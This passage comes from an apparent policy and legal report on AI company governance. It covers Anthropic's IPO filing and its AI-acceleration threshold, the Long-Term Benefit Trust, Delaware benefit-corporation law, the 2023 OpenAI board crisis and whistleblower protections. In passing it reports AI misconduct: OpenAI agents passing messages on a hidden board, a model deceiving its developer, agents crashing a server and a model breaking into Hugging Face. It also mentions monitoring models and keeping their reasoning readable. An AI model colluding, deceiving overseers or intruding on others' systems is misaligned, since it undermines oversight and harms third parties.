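Some of this information bears directly on safety. Applied to first-half revenue, the misuse estimate implies that between $800 million and $1.1 billion came from customers who were breaking the company's rules. None of the state safety laws requires companies to report that figure. The company's spending commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and they give it a reason to keep releasing products.

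The October version of the filing left out third-quarter accounts, and some readers accused Anthropic of hiding a weak quarter. Mowshowitz thought it more likely that the accounts were not ready 26 days after the quarter ended, and expected them in the next amendment. They appeared a week later and showed an operating loss, mostly from $5.0 billion of computing that Anthropic had rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts.

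One company's filing can also reveal another's business. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that SpaceX's filing revealed Anthropic's reported contract to rent computing from xAI for $1.25 billion a month while Anthropic's own filing was still confidential.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

On 10 November, in its second amendment, Anthropic disclosed that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. It determined this "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

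The threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) lists its three conditions. Anthropic must observe *or expect* two years' worth of progress in AI capabilities, at the earlier pace, within one year. AI's contribution to research, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

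Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph. In October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it announced that it had met the threshold and deleted a sentence saying that no current model exceeded it.

Liability probably explains much of this editing. The federal appeals court that covers California has held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Every director was answerable for the document, and "may imminently meet" would also have been out of date once Anthropic had made its determination. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The public seems to have learned one of the year's most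 important facts about AI development because of a rule that protects share buyers.

Anthropic's disclosure still omits which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, and when. Outsiders cannot easily get the evidence elsewhere, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on. Buyers could challenge the statement in court, because Congress excluded initial public offerings from the special protection it gives companies' forecasts. But a court would probably treat the statement as an opinion, so buyers would have to show that Anthropic did not believe it or had left out facts that undercut it.

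The determination also gives the SEC no power to slow the research. Its consequences come from Anthropic's policy, under which the company plans to record critical development work and use AI to monitor staff and models for suspicious behaviour. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### Where OpenAI and SpaceX stand

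OpenAI sent the SEC a confidential draft IPO filing in June 2026, a week after Anthropic's announcement, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that by the end of that month the company was considering a delay until 2027 in the hope of a $1 trillion valuation. The listing is now expected in the first half of 2027, and the public may not see an S-1 until shortly before it. OpenAI had wanted a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion from private investors but lowered it because demand fell short. Those investors may have seen detailed accounts, but they have no duty to share them.

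SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, so some information about xAI now reaches the public through its parent. SpaceX's third-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), shows $51.3 billion in cash and mentions a possible combination with Tesla, Musk's car company. Information about xAI is mixed in with information about rockets and satellites. Accounting rules require results for each major business segment, but not for each AI model or safety team.

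The report also gives the share counts behind Musk's control. SpaceX has about 8.25 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 5.33 billion Class B shares with ten. Class B holders therefore own 39% of the shares and cast

53.3 billion ÷ (53.3 billion + 8.25 billion) ≈ 87%

of the votes when the two classes vote together. They also elect a majority of the board by themselves. Someone with just over half of the Class B shares, or about 20% of the company, could choose most of its directors. Musk holds such a majority, according to SpaceX's registration statement.

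SpaceX and Anthropic count as "controlled companies" on Nasdaq. Nasdaq doesn't require these companies to have a majority of independent directors, though they still need an independent audit committee. SpaceX told investors it intended to use such exemptions.

### What investors do not need to know

Securities disclosure rules cover "material" information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would consider important. To judge whether an event that may never happen is material, courts weigh its probability against the size of its effect on the company, which can be far smaller than its effect on everyone else.

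Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage to the public, and that the company would then lose $50 billion through compensation payments and lost sales. The expected cost is $10 billion for the public and $500 million for shareholders. The shareholders' cost is 0.025% of the value of a $2 trillion company, which is roughly what Anthropic was worth when trading opened. The company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that investors did not need the details of the risk, though a safety regulator would want all of them.

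Rules that require companies to disclose incidents quickly have a similar gap. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material. The rule defines an incident as a threat to the company's own systems or data, so it may not cover a case where the company's model breaks into someone else's systems.

Readers may learn little even from required disclosures. A company has a legal reason to list every risk it can think of, because it can cite the warnings if investors sue, but such a list does not show which risks worry the board. Mowshowitz called most of Anthropic's S-1 repetitive boilerplate. He also thought the company played down the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal business.

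### Does a listing make insiders more accountable?

The main argument that a stock market listing makes an AI company more open is that the company must keep publishing accounts and updating its risk warnings, whereas a private company can choose what to tell each investor. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company personally certify each regular report, and a wilfully false certificate can bring up to 20 years in prison. Analysts have a financial reason to look for mistakes, as do short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Insiders also hold shares whose price can drop within minutes of bad news, which makes concealing an incident riskier and preventing one more valuable.

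The opposing argument is that investors reward growth. If delaying a model for three months of tests costs $5 billion in sales, shareholders will see the loss in the next report, but not the accident that the tests may have prevented. Staff with shares to sell may also become less willing to support a delay. Altman cited the safety work ahead as a reason for not listing in 2026, which suggests that he saw some conflict between that work and going public, though weak demand from investors gave him another reason to wait.

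Founder control lets Anthropic's founders ignore both shareholders who want faster releases and those who think the company is taking too many risks. *SpaceX (SPAX) IPO Gives Musk Majority Control While Investors Face Losses* (Scott, 2026) likewise describes SpaceX investors as having limited legal rights. The founders' intentions therefore matter more than shareholders' votes.

The argument that going public makes an AI company more accountable is stronger for information than for leverage. Anthropic published more about its finances in two weeks than in the previous five years, and a false statement could now cost it billions of dollars. But a company can carry out a dangerous decision and still comply with securities law if it describes the decision accurately. The pressure on Anthropic to make a profit predates its listing, because it signed most of its computing contracts while it was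 private.

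## Corporate law, mission trusts and shareholder suits

Corporate law covers what directors owe a company's shareholders when making decisions. It comes from the state where the company is incorporated and is separate from securities law, which covers what the company tells its shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their directors must also consider people who own no shares, though those people have almost no way to enforce that duty.

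### What the directors of a Delaware PBC owe

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company and the company's public purpose, but it makes this duty easy to meet. A decision satisfies the duty if the director was informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it.

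If a board reads the test results for a risky model, discusses them for an hour and votes to release it, a judge would probably uphold the vote under the business judgment rule. The judge would be just as likely to uphold a vote to wait a year. The rule therefore protects cautious directors from impatient shareholders more than it protects the public from reckless directors.

The "disinterested" condition is also weaker than it sounds, because owning the company's shares does not normally count as a conflict. Anthropic's co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. A founder on the board could vote to release a model that might double their value and still count as disinterested.

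Directors who fail to balance the three interests have not acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless they had a conflict of interest or the charter is stricter. Most Delaware companies exempt their directors from paying damages for breaches that involve neither disloyalty nor bad faith. A shareholder who won would therefore more likely get an order blocking the decision than money from the directors.

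Only shareholders can bring such a case, and in an unlisted company they must own at least 2% of the shares, alone or as a group. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a lawsuit then required a stake of about $19 billion. Since its listing in November, about 24,100 shares, worth $2 million at the offering price, would be enough. OpenAI is still unlisted, and the minimum would be $25 billion at its target valuation of $1.25 trillion. Few holders other than its nonprofit, Microsoft and the largest funds could meet it.

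Customers and the public cannot sue over this duty to balance interests. Under the statute, having an interest in the public benefit does not by itself mean that directors owe them a duty. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI over the break-in, but it could not sue OpenAI's directors for failing to balance Hugging Face's interests against the shareholders'.

The PBC chapter gives an attorney general no role either. Delaware's attorney general could ask a court to revoke a PBC's charter, but that would be an extreme response to poor balancing. No one appears to have tried it over a neglected mission. OpenAI is an exception only because two states negotiated extra promises from it.

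A PBC must also send its shareholders a statement on its public benefit at least every two years. The board chooses the goals and the measures, then assesses the company's success. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that. Anthropic has chosen to publish a report every year. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five goals, the first being that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith, but readers still depend on the evidence the company chooses to include.

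### Inspecting books and records

Shareholders who suspect wrongdoing can demand company records before they sue. In Delaware, one share is enough if the shareholder has a proper purpose and some credible basis for the suspicion.

This right has helped shareholders bring cases about safety. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. A shareholder obtained board records that showed no regular discussion of food safety, and in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let his lawsuit proceed. It held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to the business. Boeing's shareholders made a similar claim over the 737 MAX crashes and settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

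Dangerous behaviour by models is plausibly a central risk for an AI developer. The 2% minimum shareholding does not apply to these oversight claims, because they concern directors' duty of loyalty rather than their duty to balance interests. But the shareholder must have owned shares when the directors failed in their oversight, so people who first bought Anthropic shares in November cannot sue over the summer's incidents.

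In March 2025, Delaware's legislature narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. The law now lists the records a shareholder can normally see, mostly formal documents such as the charter, minutes, papers given to directors and annual accounts. Emails and chat messages are not on the list. A judge can order the company to produce other specific records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that those records are necessary.

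An OpenAI shareholder might therefore learn whether the board discussed the hacking tests in June 2026. She would probably not get the messages in which staff decided on 27 June that the tests could continue. If the minutes don't mention the tests, she could more easily argue that the board failed to monitor them, as in the Blue Bell case. She would still not know who knew about the warning signs and kept them from the board.

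Large investors usually rely on contracts instead. A typical agreement gives them regular accounts and budgets, and sometimes a board seat, though these information rights normally end when the company goes public. Contracts can also give an investor leverage that its shares do not. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, while Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Google's leverage would push Anthropic towards faster sales, which may not be what a safety regulator wants.

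Contracts can also take away shareholders' rights. Private technology companies often make employees waive their inspection rights when they accept shares, so a researcher who knows which records to request may have no right to request them. In 2023 a Delaware judge held that experienced investors could agree in advance not to sue over some breaches of fiduciary duty, though not over intentional wrongdoing.

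### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that public benefit corporation (PBC) status does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". To address this, the company let a group of people with no financial stake in it choose most of the board.

**The trustees.** Four of the Trust's five seats were filled in late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the Trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz says the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". An earlier trustee, Paul Christiano, specialised in AI safety and now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

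Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. The founders helped pick the first trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calling the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Since the listing, the founders have used their special share to decide who fills the other three seats.

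| Who elects them | Directors in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |
| The founders' share, after the listing | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi |

Anthropic announced in April that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority of the board, according to a statement quoted by the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The trustees had not replaced him by late October, so for about five months they had chosen only half of the sitting directors. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke tied board votes.

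Filling the seat may not fully restore the Trust's majority, because the Trust controls only three of its four seats outright and needs the fourth for a majority. If the trustees choose someone for this "designated" seat, or remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and send the decision to a vote of employees. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes this check. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

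An earlier version of Anthropic's charter gave the Trust five days' notice before anyone transferred a majority of the voting power, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The version that loops read in October also required notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model. It is unclear whether trustees routinely receive safety test results or incident reports.

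Accounts differ on what the trustees can do with this information. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Both could be right if the Trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects.

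In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote that a supermajority of shareholders could amend the Trust and its powers, as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. They said the company and certain groups of long-term shareholders could enforce the trust agreement, but named no one who could do so on behalf of humanity, the Trust's intended beneficiary.

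*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the concern that the unpublished trust agreement might clearly show that the Trust had no real power. A Trust that investors could easily overrule would be little more than an advisory panel. loops found nothing in the charter that lets shareholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement.

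The listing seems to have changed who can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees do so together. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on certain limited matters. If he is right, the Trust is now better protected from outside investors who want faster profits, but the people it is supposed to supervise can overrule it.

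The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace the whole board at one meeting. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

### The five days when OpenAI fired Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had more formal power in November 2023 than Anthropic's Trust has now. The nonprofit's six directors controlled the whole business, and no shareholder could remove them. On 17 November, four of them dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

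Investors had little legal basis for a challenge. OpenAI had warned them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and its operating agreement put the nonprofit's mission ahead of their profits. Some investors still consulted lawyers. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

But Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of its technology. On 20 November it announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and it was willing to hire their colleagues too. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Many employees were loyal to Altman. They also had money at stake, because his dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI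 at $86 billion.

The directors could dismiss a chief executive but had no way to make hundreds of researchers stay. If they had held out, they might have kept legal control of a company with few staff while Microsoft rebuilt the company's work elsewhere.

The four OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in November 2023 lacked information and allies. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from Twitter. The directors had no permanent successor ready, and their first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, signed the employees' letter demanding that the board resign. The directors gave staff no detailed account of what Altman had done, so employees had little reason to take their side.

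By late on 21 November, Altman had agreed to return. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. According to Stokel-Walker, a law firm's review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about safety, had led to the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

The crisis is therefore an imperfect guide to what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. Employees who would not accept losing their chief executive over a model might still accept a delay, especially if they had seen the test results themselves. But a board that acts without explaining itself will probably lose to a popular leader, whatever its legal powers.

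### How xAI dropped its public mission

Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's PBC. By May 2024 the company had become an ordinary corporation. It did not announce the change, which CNBC reported from state records only in August 2025. Musk was suing OpenAI during much of that time for allegedly abandoning its mission.

A benefit corporation in Nevada generally needs a two-thirds shareholder vote to change form. That is a low barrier if the founder and a few friendly investors hold most of the shares. Delaware had a similar rule until 2020. Now a public benefit corporation there can usually drop its mission with board approval and a simple majority of shareholder votes, unless its charter requires more.

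Anthropic's founders have that majority on most matters, but the board would have to propose the change first, and the Trust elects most of the board's members. According to KSL, the filing also obliges directors to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose even if someone who does not share the mission acquires the Trust's special share. OpenAI would have to follow the approval and notice steps in its agreement with California.

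### Moving to Nevada or Texas

Insiders can also change the corporate law that governs a company, while keeping its form, by reincorporating it in another state. Its offices and staff don't have to move.

In January 2024, a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla in a case brought by a shareholder who owned nine shares when he sued. Within weeks, SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas, and Tesla followed in June. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the pay in December 2025. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, so people who invest in xAI through SpaceX have the rights that Texas law gives them.

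| | Delaware | Nevada | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting records | Any shareholder with a proper purpose; mostly formal documents | Financial records only for holders of 15%, with an exemption for many listed companies | Six months' ownership or 5% of the shares; most emails and messages excluded |
| Suing on the company's behalf | No minimum stake, except over a PBC's balancing duty | No minimum stake | Listed companies may require up to 3% |
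| When directors may have to pay | Disloyalty or bad faith, and gross carelessness unless the charter excuses it | Intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law | Much the same as Nevada for listed companies |

SpaceX has about 13.6 billion shares. If it required the full 3% stake for a suit on its behalf, the shareholders suing would need about 407 million shares between them. Someone with nine shares could not bring such a suit unless large funds joined.

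Delaware's courts do little to stop companies from leaving. In February 2025, the state's Supreme Court considered a plan to move TripAdvisor's incorporation to Nevada. Minority shareholders objected that the company's controlling shareholder and directors wanted protection from lawsuits. The court treated the move as an ordinary business decision because no particular lawsuit was expected. Insiders who control the votes can therefore often move their company to a state with more lenient law, provided they do so before a particular lawsuit is expected.

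OpenAI does not have to give California advance notice solely for reincorporating elsewhere, but its nonprofit would still have to approve any charter change involved.

### Restraint that depends on consent

Supporters of these structures can point to the legal powers they create. The Trust can remove directors whom outside investors cannot. PBC status lets a board turn down billions of dollars in sales for safety without much fear of losing a lawsuit. These powers may also have an effect without being used, if executives drop plans they expect the Trust's directors to reject. Frazier calls Anthropic's arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen".

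Sceptics reply that the insiders designed these structures and can often undo them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that even a well-designed body has difficulty resisting people with enormous financial incentives, and that formal power in an AI company may not match real power. Frazier himself has seen no explicit rule that Anthropic's executives must defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations about such a release and the chief executive decides, but the nonprofit's safety committee can intervene.

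The sceptics' argument is stronger when insiders are united. If Anthropic's founders and staff all wanted to release a model, the trustees could object, replace three directors and perhaps delay the release, but they would probably lose a prolonged fight. The structures restrain outside investors, and they could also matter when insiders disagree. A trustee who could show employees evidence of a serious danger might win the vote on the designated director, and with it a majority of the board. Anthropic's staff could settle the dispute through that vote, whereas OpenAI's staff could only threaten to resign.

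Such a vote would still not be independent, because Anthropic's employees own shares whose value depends on the company's growth, and they work for the executives whose plans they would be judging. No public record shows that the Trust has overruled management. The two may have agreed, or the trustees may have avoided disputes they expected to lose.

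## Whistleblowers and confidentiality agreements

OpenAI's staff brought Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave together. A single employee can also affect a company by telling an outsider what happened inside it. This can help investigators, who have to describe the documents they want and rarely learn about the most damaging ones from the company's own statements.

When Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026, the company referred him to a conference talk, a blog post, technical reports and the assessments by METR and Redwood Research, according to his office. OpenAI did not mention that two employees had warned executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives had replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.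 *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which House Democrats, who had learned of the warnings from The New York Times, complained about the omission.

An investigator who knows about such a warning can ask for messages between particular people in a particular month, instead of everything about testing. A company can't easily answer that request with policies and summaries. The investigator still needs the documents, because the employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge.

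### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign. He said he had given up at least 85% of his family's net worth, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. He still could not say everything he knew, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when OpenAI hired him.

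The news site Vox reported the exit terms on 17 May. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known the terms allowed it. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the ban on criticizing the company, except where the company had also agreed not to criticize them.

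Ordinary confidentiality agreements stayed in place. In June, current and former OpenAI staff published an open letter asking AI companies to let employees raise concerns publicly as well as internally, as The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reported. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get permission before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures. Senators then asked the company about its agreements, but the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, called their requests "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty.

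### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 also added whistleblower rules to California's Labor Code. They give the strongest protection to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who tests models for deception almost certainly qualifies, but a salesperson does not. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests the definition could also include anyone who works on information security, since these rules count some thefts of model weights as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt. No court appears to have settled the question.

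A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's reporting rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. She needs reasonable cause for her belief but does not have to be right. Suppose a security engineer had seen OpenAI's agents passing messages in May and told the attorney general in late June that the company had failed to report a model that deceived it. The law could protect her even if officials later decided OpenAI had not needed to file a report.

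The bar for reporting a danger is high because SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds for a catastrophic risk also apply to these reports. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify. A cyberattack directed by a person would not qualify either, however large. An employee may therefore have to estimate casualties before she knows whether the law protects her.

A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. She does not have to complain internally first. The law does not expressly protect her if she tells a journalist or the public, even in an emergency. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress, so reporting to one might be riskier than reporting to the Federal Trade Commission.

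Developers may not use a contract to prevent these reports or punish anyone for making them. They must also remind covered employees of their rights.

A large developer must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, it must share each report and its response with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. If someone had used this channel in late May to report the agents' message board, OpenAI's directors should probably have heard about it by the end of June, before the agents crashed an internal server.

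The anonymous channel may not keep an employee's identity secret. The law does not forbid a company from working out who wrote a report, which could be easy if only a dozen people knew about the problem. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she can claim protection against retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for that belief.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. If a jury thought it 60% likely that the company would have fired her anyway, the company would win under the ordinary civil standard but should lose under this one. The court can order the company to stop the retaliation while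 the case continues, and in deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether other employees would otherwise be afraid to speak. If she wins, the company may have to pay her legal fees.

LawAI puts the state's own penalty at up to $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum fine for failing to report the incident. A lawsuit over a well-paid researcher's lost salary and shares could cost the company far more.

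From 2027, the attorney general must give the legislature and governor a yearly summary of these reports, with the details combined and anonymised. The reports are exempt from the public records law. The exemption does not mention the summary, so the public should be able to read it, though it might not show which company had the most complaints. The attorney general can also pass individual reports to the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies.

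### Did late amendments exclude most workers?

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* made a similar complaint. A California State Assembly analysis confirms that the amendments made contractors ineligible. If "covered employee" means only a developer's safety team, the new rules exclude most of the developer's workforce.

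According to LawAI, California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, and SB 53 leaves it intact. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to a superior. SB 53 gave those employees more violations to report by making it illegal for a developer to ignore its own safety framework or make materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk. A salesperson who learns that the company lied about its safety tests is therefore protected when reporting it to the attorney general.

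Most employees have some protection, but the critics are right about two groups. An employee outside the safety team may have no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The vaguer a company's framework is, the more dangers will break no law. Contractors are worse off, because neither law protects them even if they report a clear violation. Developers often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses, so an employee and a contractor could run the same test, and only the employee could safely report the result.

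### Federal and European rules

Other whistleblower laws cover different people and different subjects.

| | SEC rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 2011 | A bill in Congress | Covers AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 |
| Whom it covers | Anyone who contacts the SEC; protection from dismissal is mainly for employees | Current and former employees and contractors | Staff, contractors, job applicants, former staff and shareholders |
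| What they can report | Possible breaches of securities law | Violations of federal law, security lapses and mishandled dangers to the public | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Outside recipients | The SEC | Federal officials and Congress | National authorities, EU bodies and sometimes the public |

The SEC forbids anyone, including private companies, to impede a person from contacting it about a possible violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff give up whistleblower awards. Those awards are 10–30% of what the SEC collects in a case with penalties above $1 million. An employee whose tip led the SEC to collect $100 million would receive at least $10 million, which could make up for a lot of lost equity.

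However, the tip has to concern securities law. An OpenAI researcher could tell the SEC that the company had lied to investors about its safety tests, but a tip about a dangerous model would probably not qualify if the company had said nothing false about the model. Anthropic's staff gained some further protection when the company listed its shares in November, because federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a manager.

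The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of the gap. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect someone who reports a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, and it sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. Contracts could not waive its protections, and an employee who won her case could get her job back and twice her lost pay. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber. If it is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

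The EU directive protects people who go public about an imminent danger to the public, or who reported a breach and nobody took appropriate action in time. LawAI notes that it also covers family members, which could matter in San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. But EU countries apply the directive through their own laws. An employee in OpenAI's Dublin office could rely on Irish law, but a colleague in San Francisco who sent the same tip to the EU's AI Office would probably have no European remedy if OpenAI fired her.

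### The dismissals of autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. California subpoenaed the company the same week. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* presents the dismissals as a sign that safety researchers' growing influence has limits.

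According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that on 9 October the company called this a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs. It adds that the firings followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room,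 so the company had other reasons to worry about leaks.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Each gave a separate account in the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

- **Korbak** says the company was still writing its policies during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. He considered close contact with outside investigators essential to building trust.
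- **Balesni** was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of bad behaviour. He says that directors and senior executives knew about this work, that he checked in with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and that after opening a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes.

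They also deny leaking a story about less readable model designs to The Information. In their letter, they warn that former colleagues are now afraid to work with outside experts. The company has not publicly identified the information it believes the three shared, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

OpenAI had some reason to object to disappearing messages. Attorneys general had told the company in August to preserve evidence about the break-in, and the chats might have been part of that evidence if they concerned the investigation. But OpenAI had itself asked outside groups to investigate, and Korbak's job required him to talk to some of them.

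In a similar dispute in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shown a safety document to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive.

Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI in a letter of 29 October to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They gave the company until 13 November to say what the three fired employees had shared and with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. The lawmakers could not compel the company to reply, but a committee could subpoena the information once Democrats take the majority in January.

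### Would California law protect such a disclosure?

All three researchers would have a good argument that they were covered employees, because their jobs included testing alignment, investigating incidents and writing arguments about whether models were safe. They would still have to show what they reported, to whom, and why OpenAI dismissed them.

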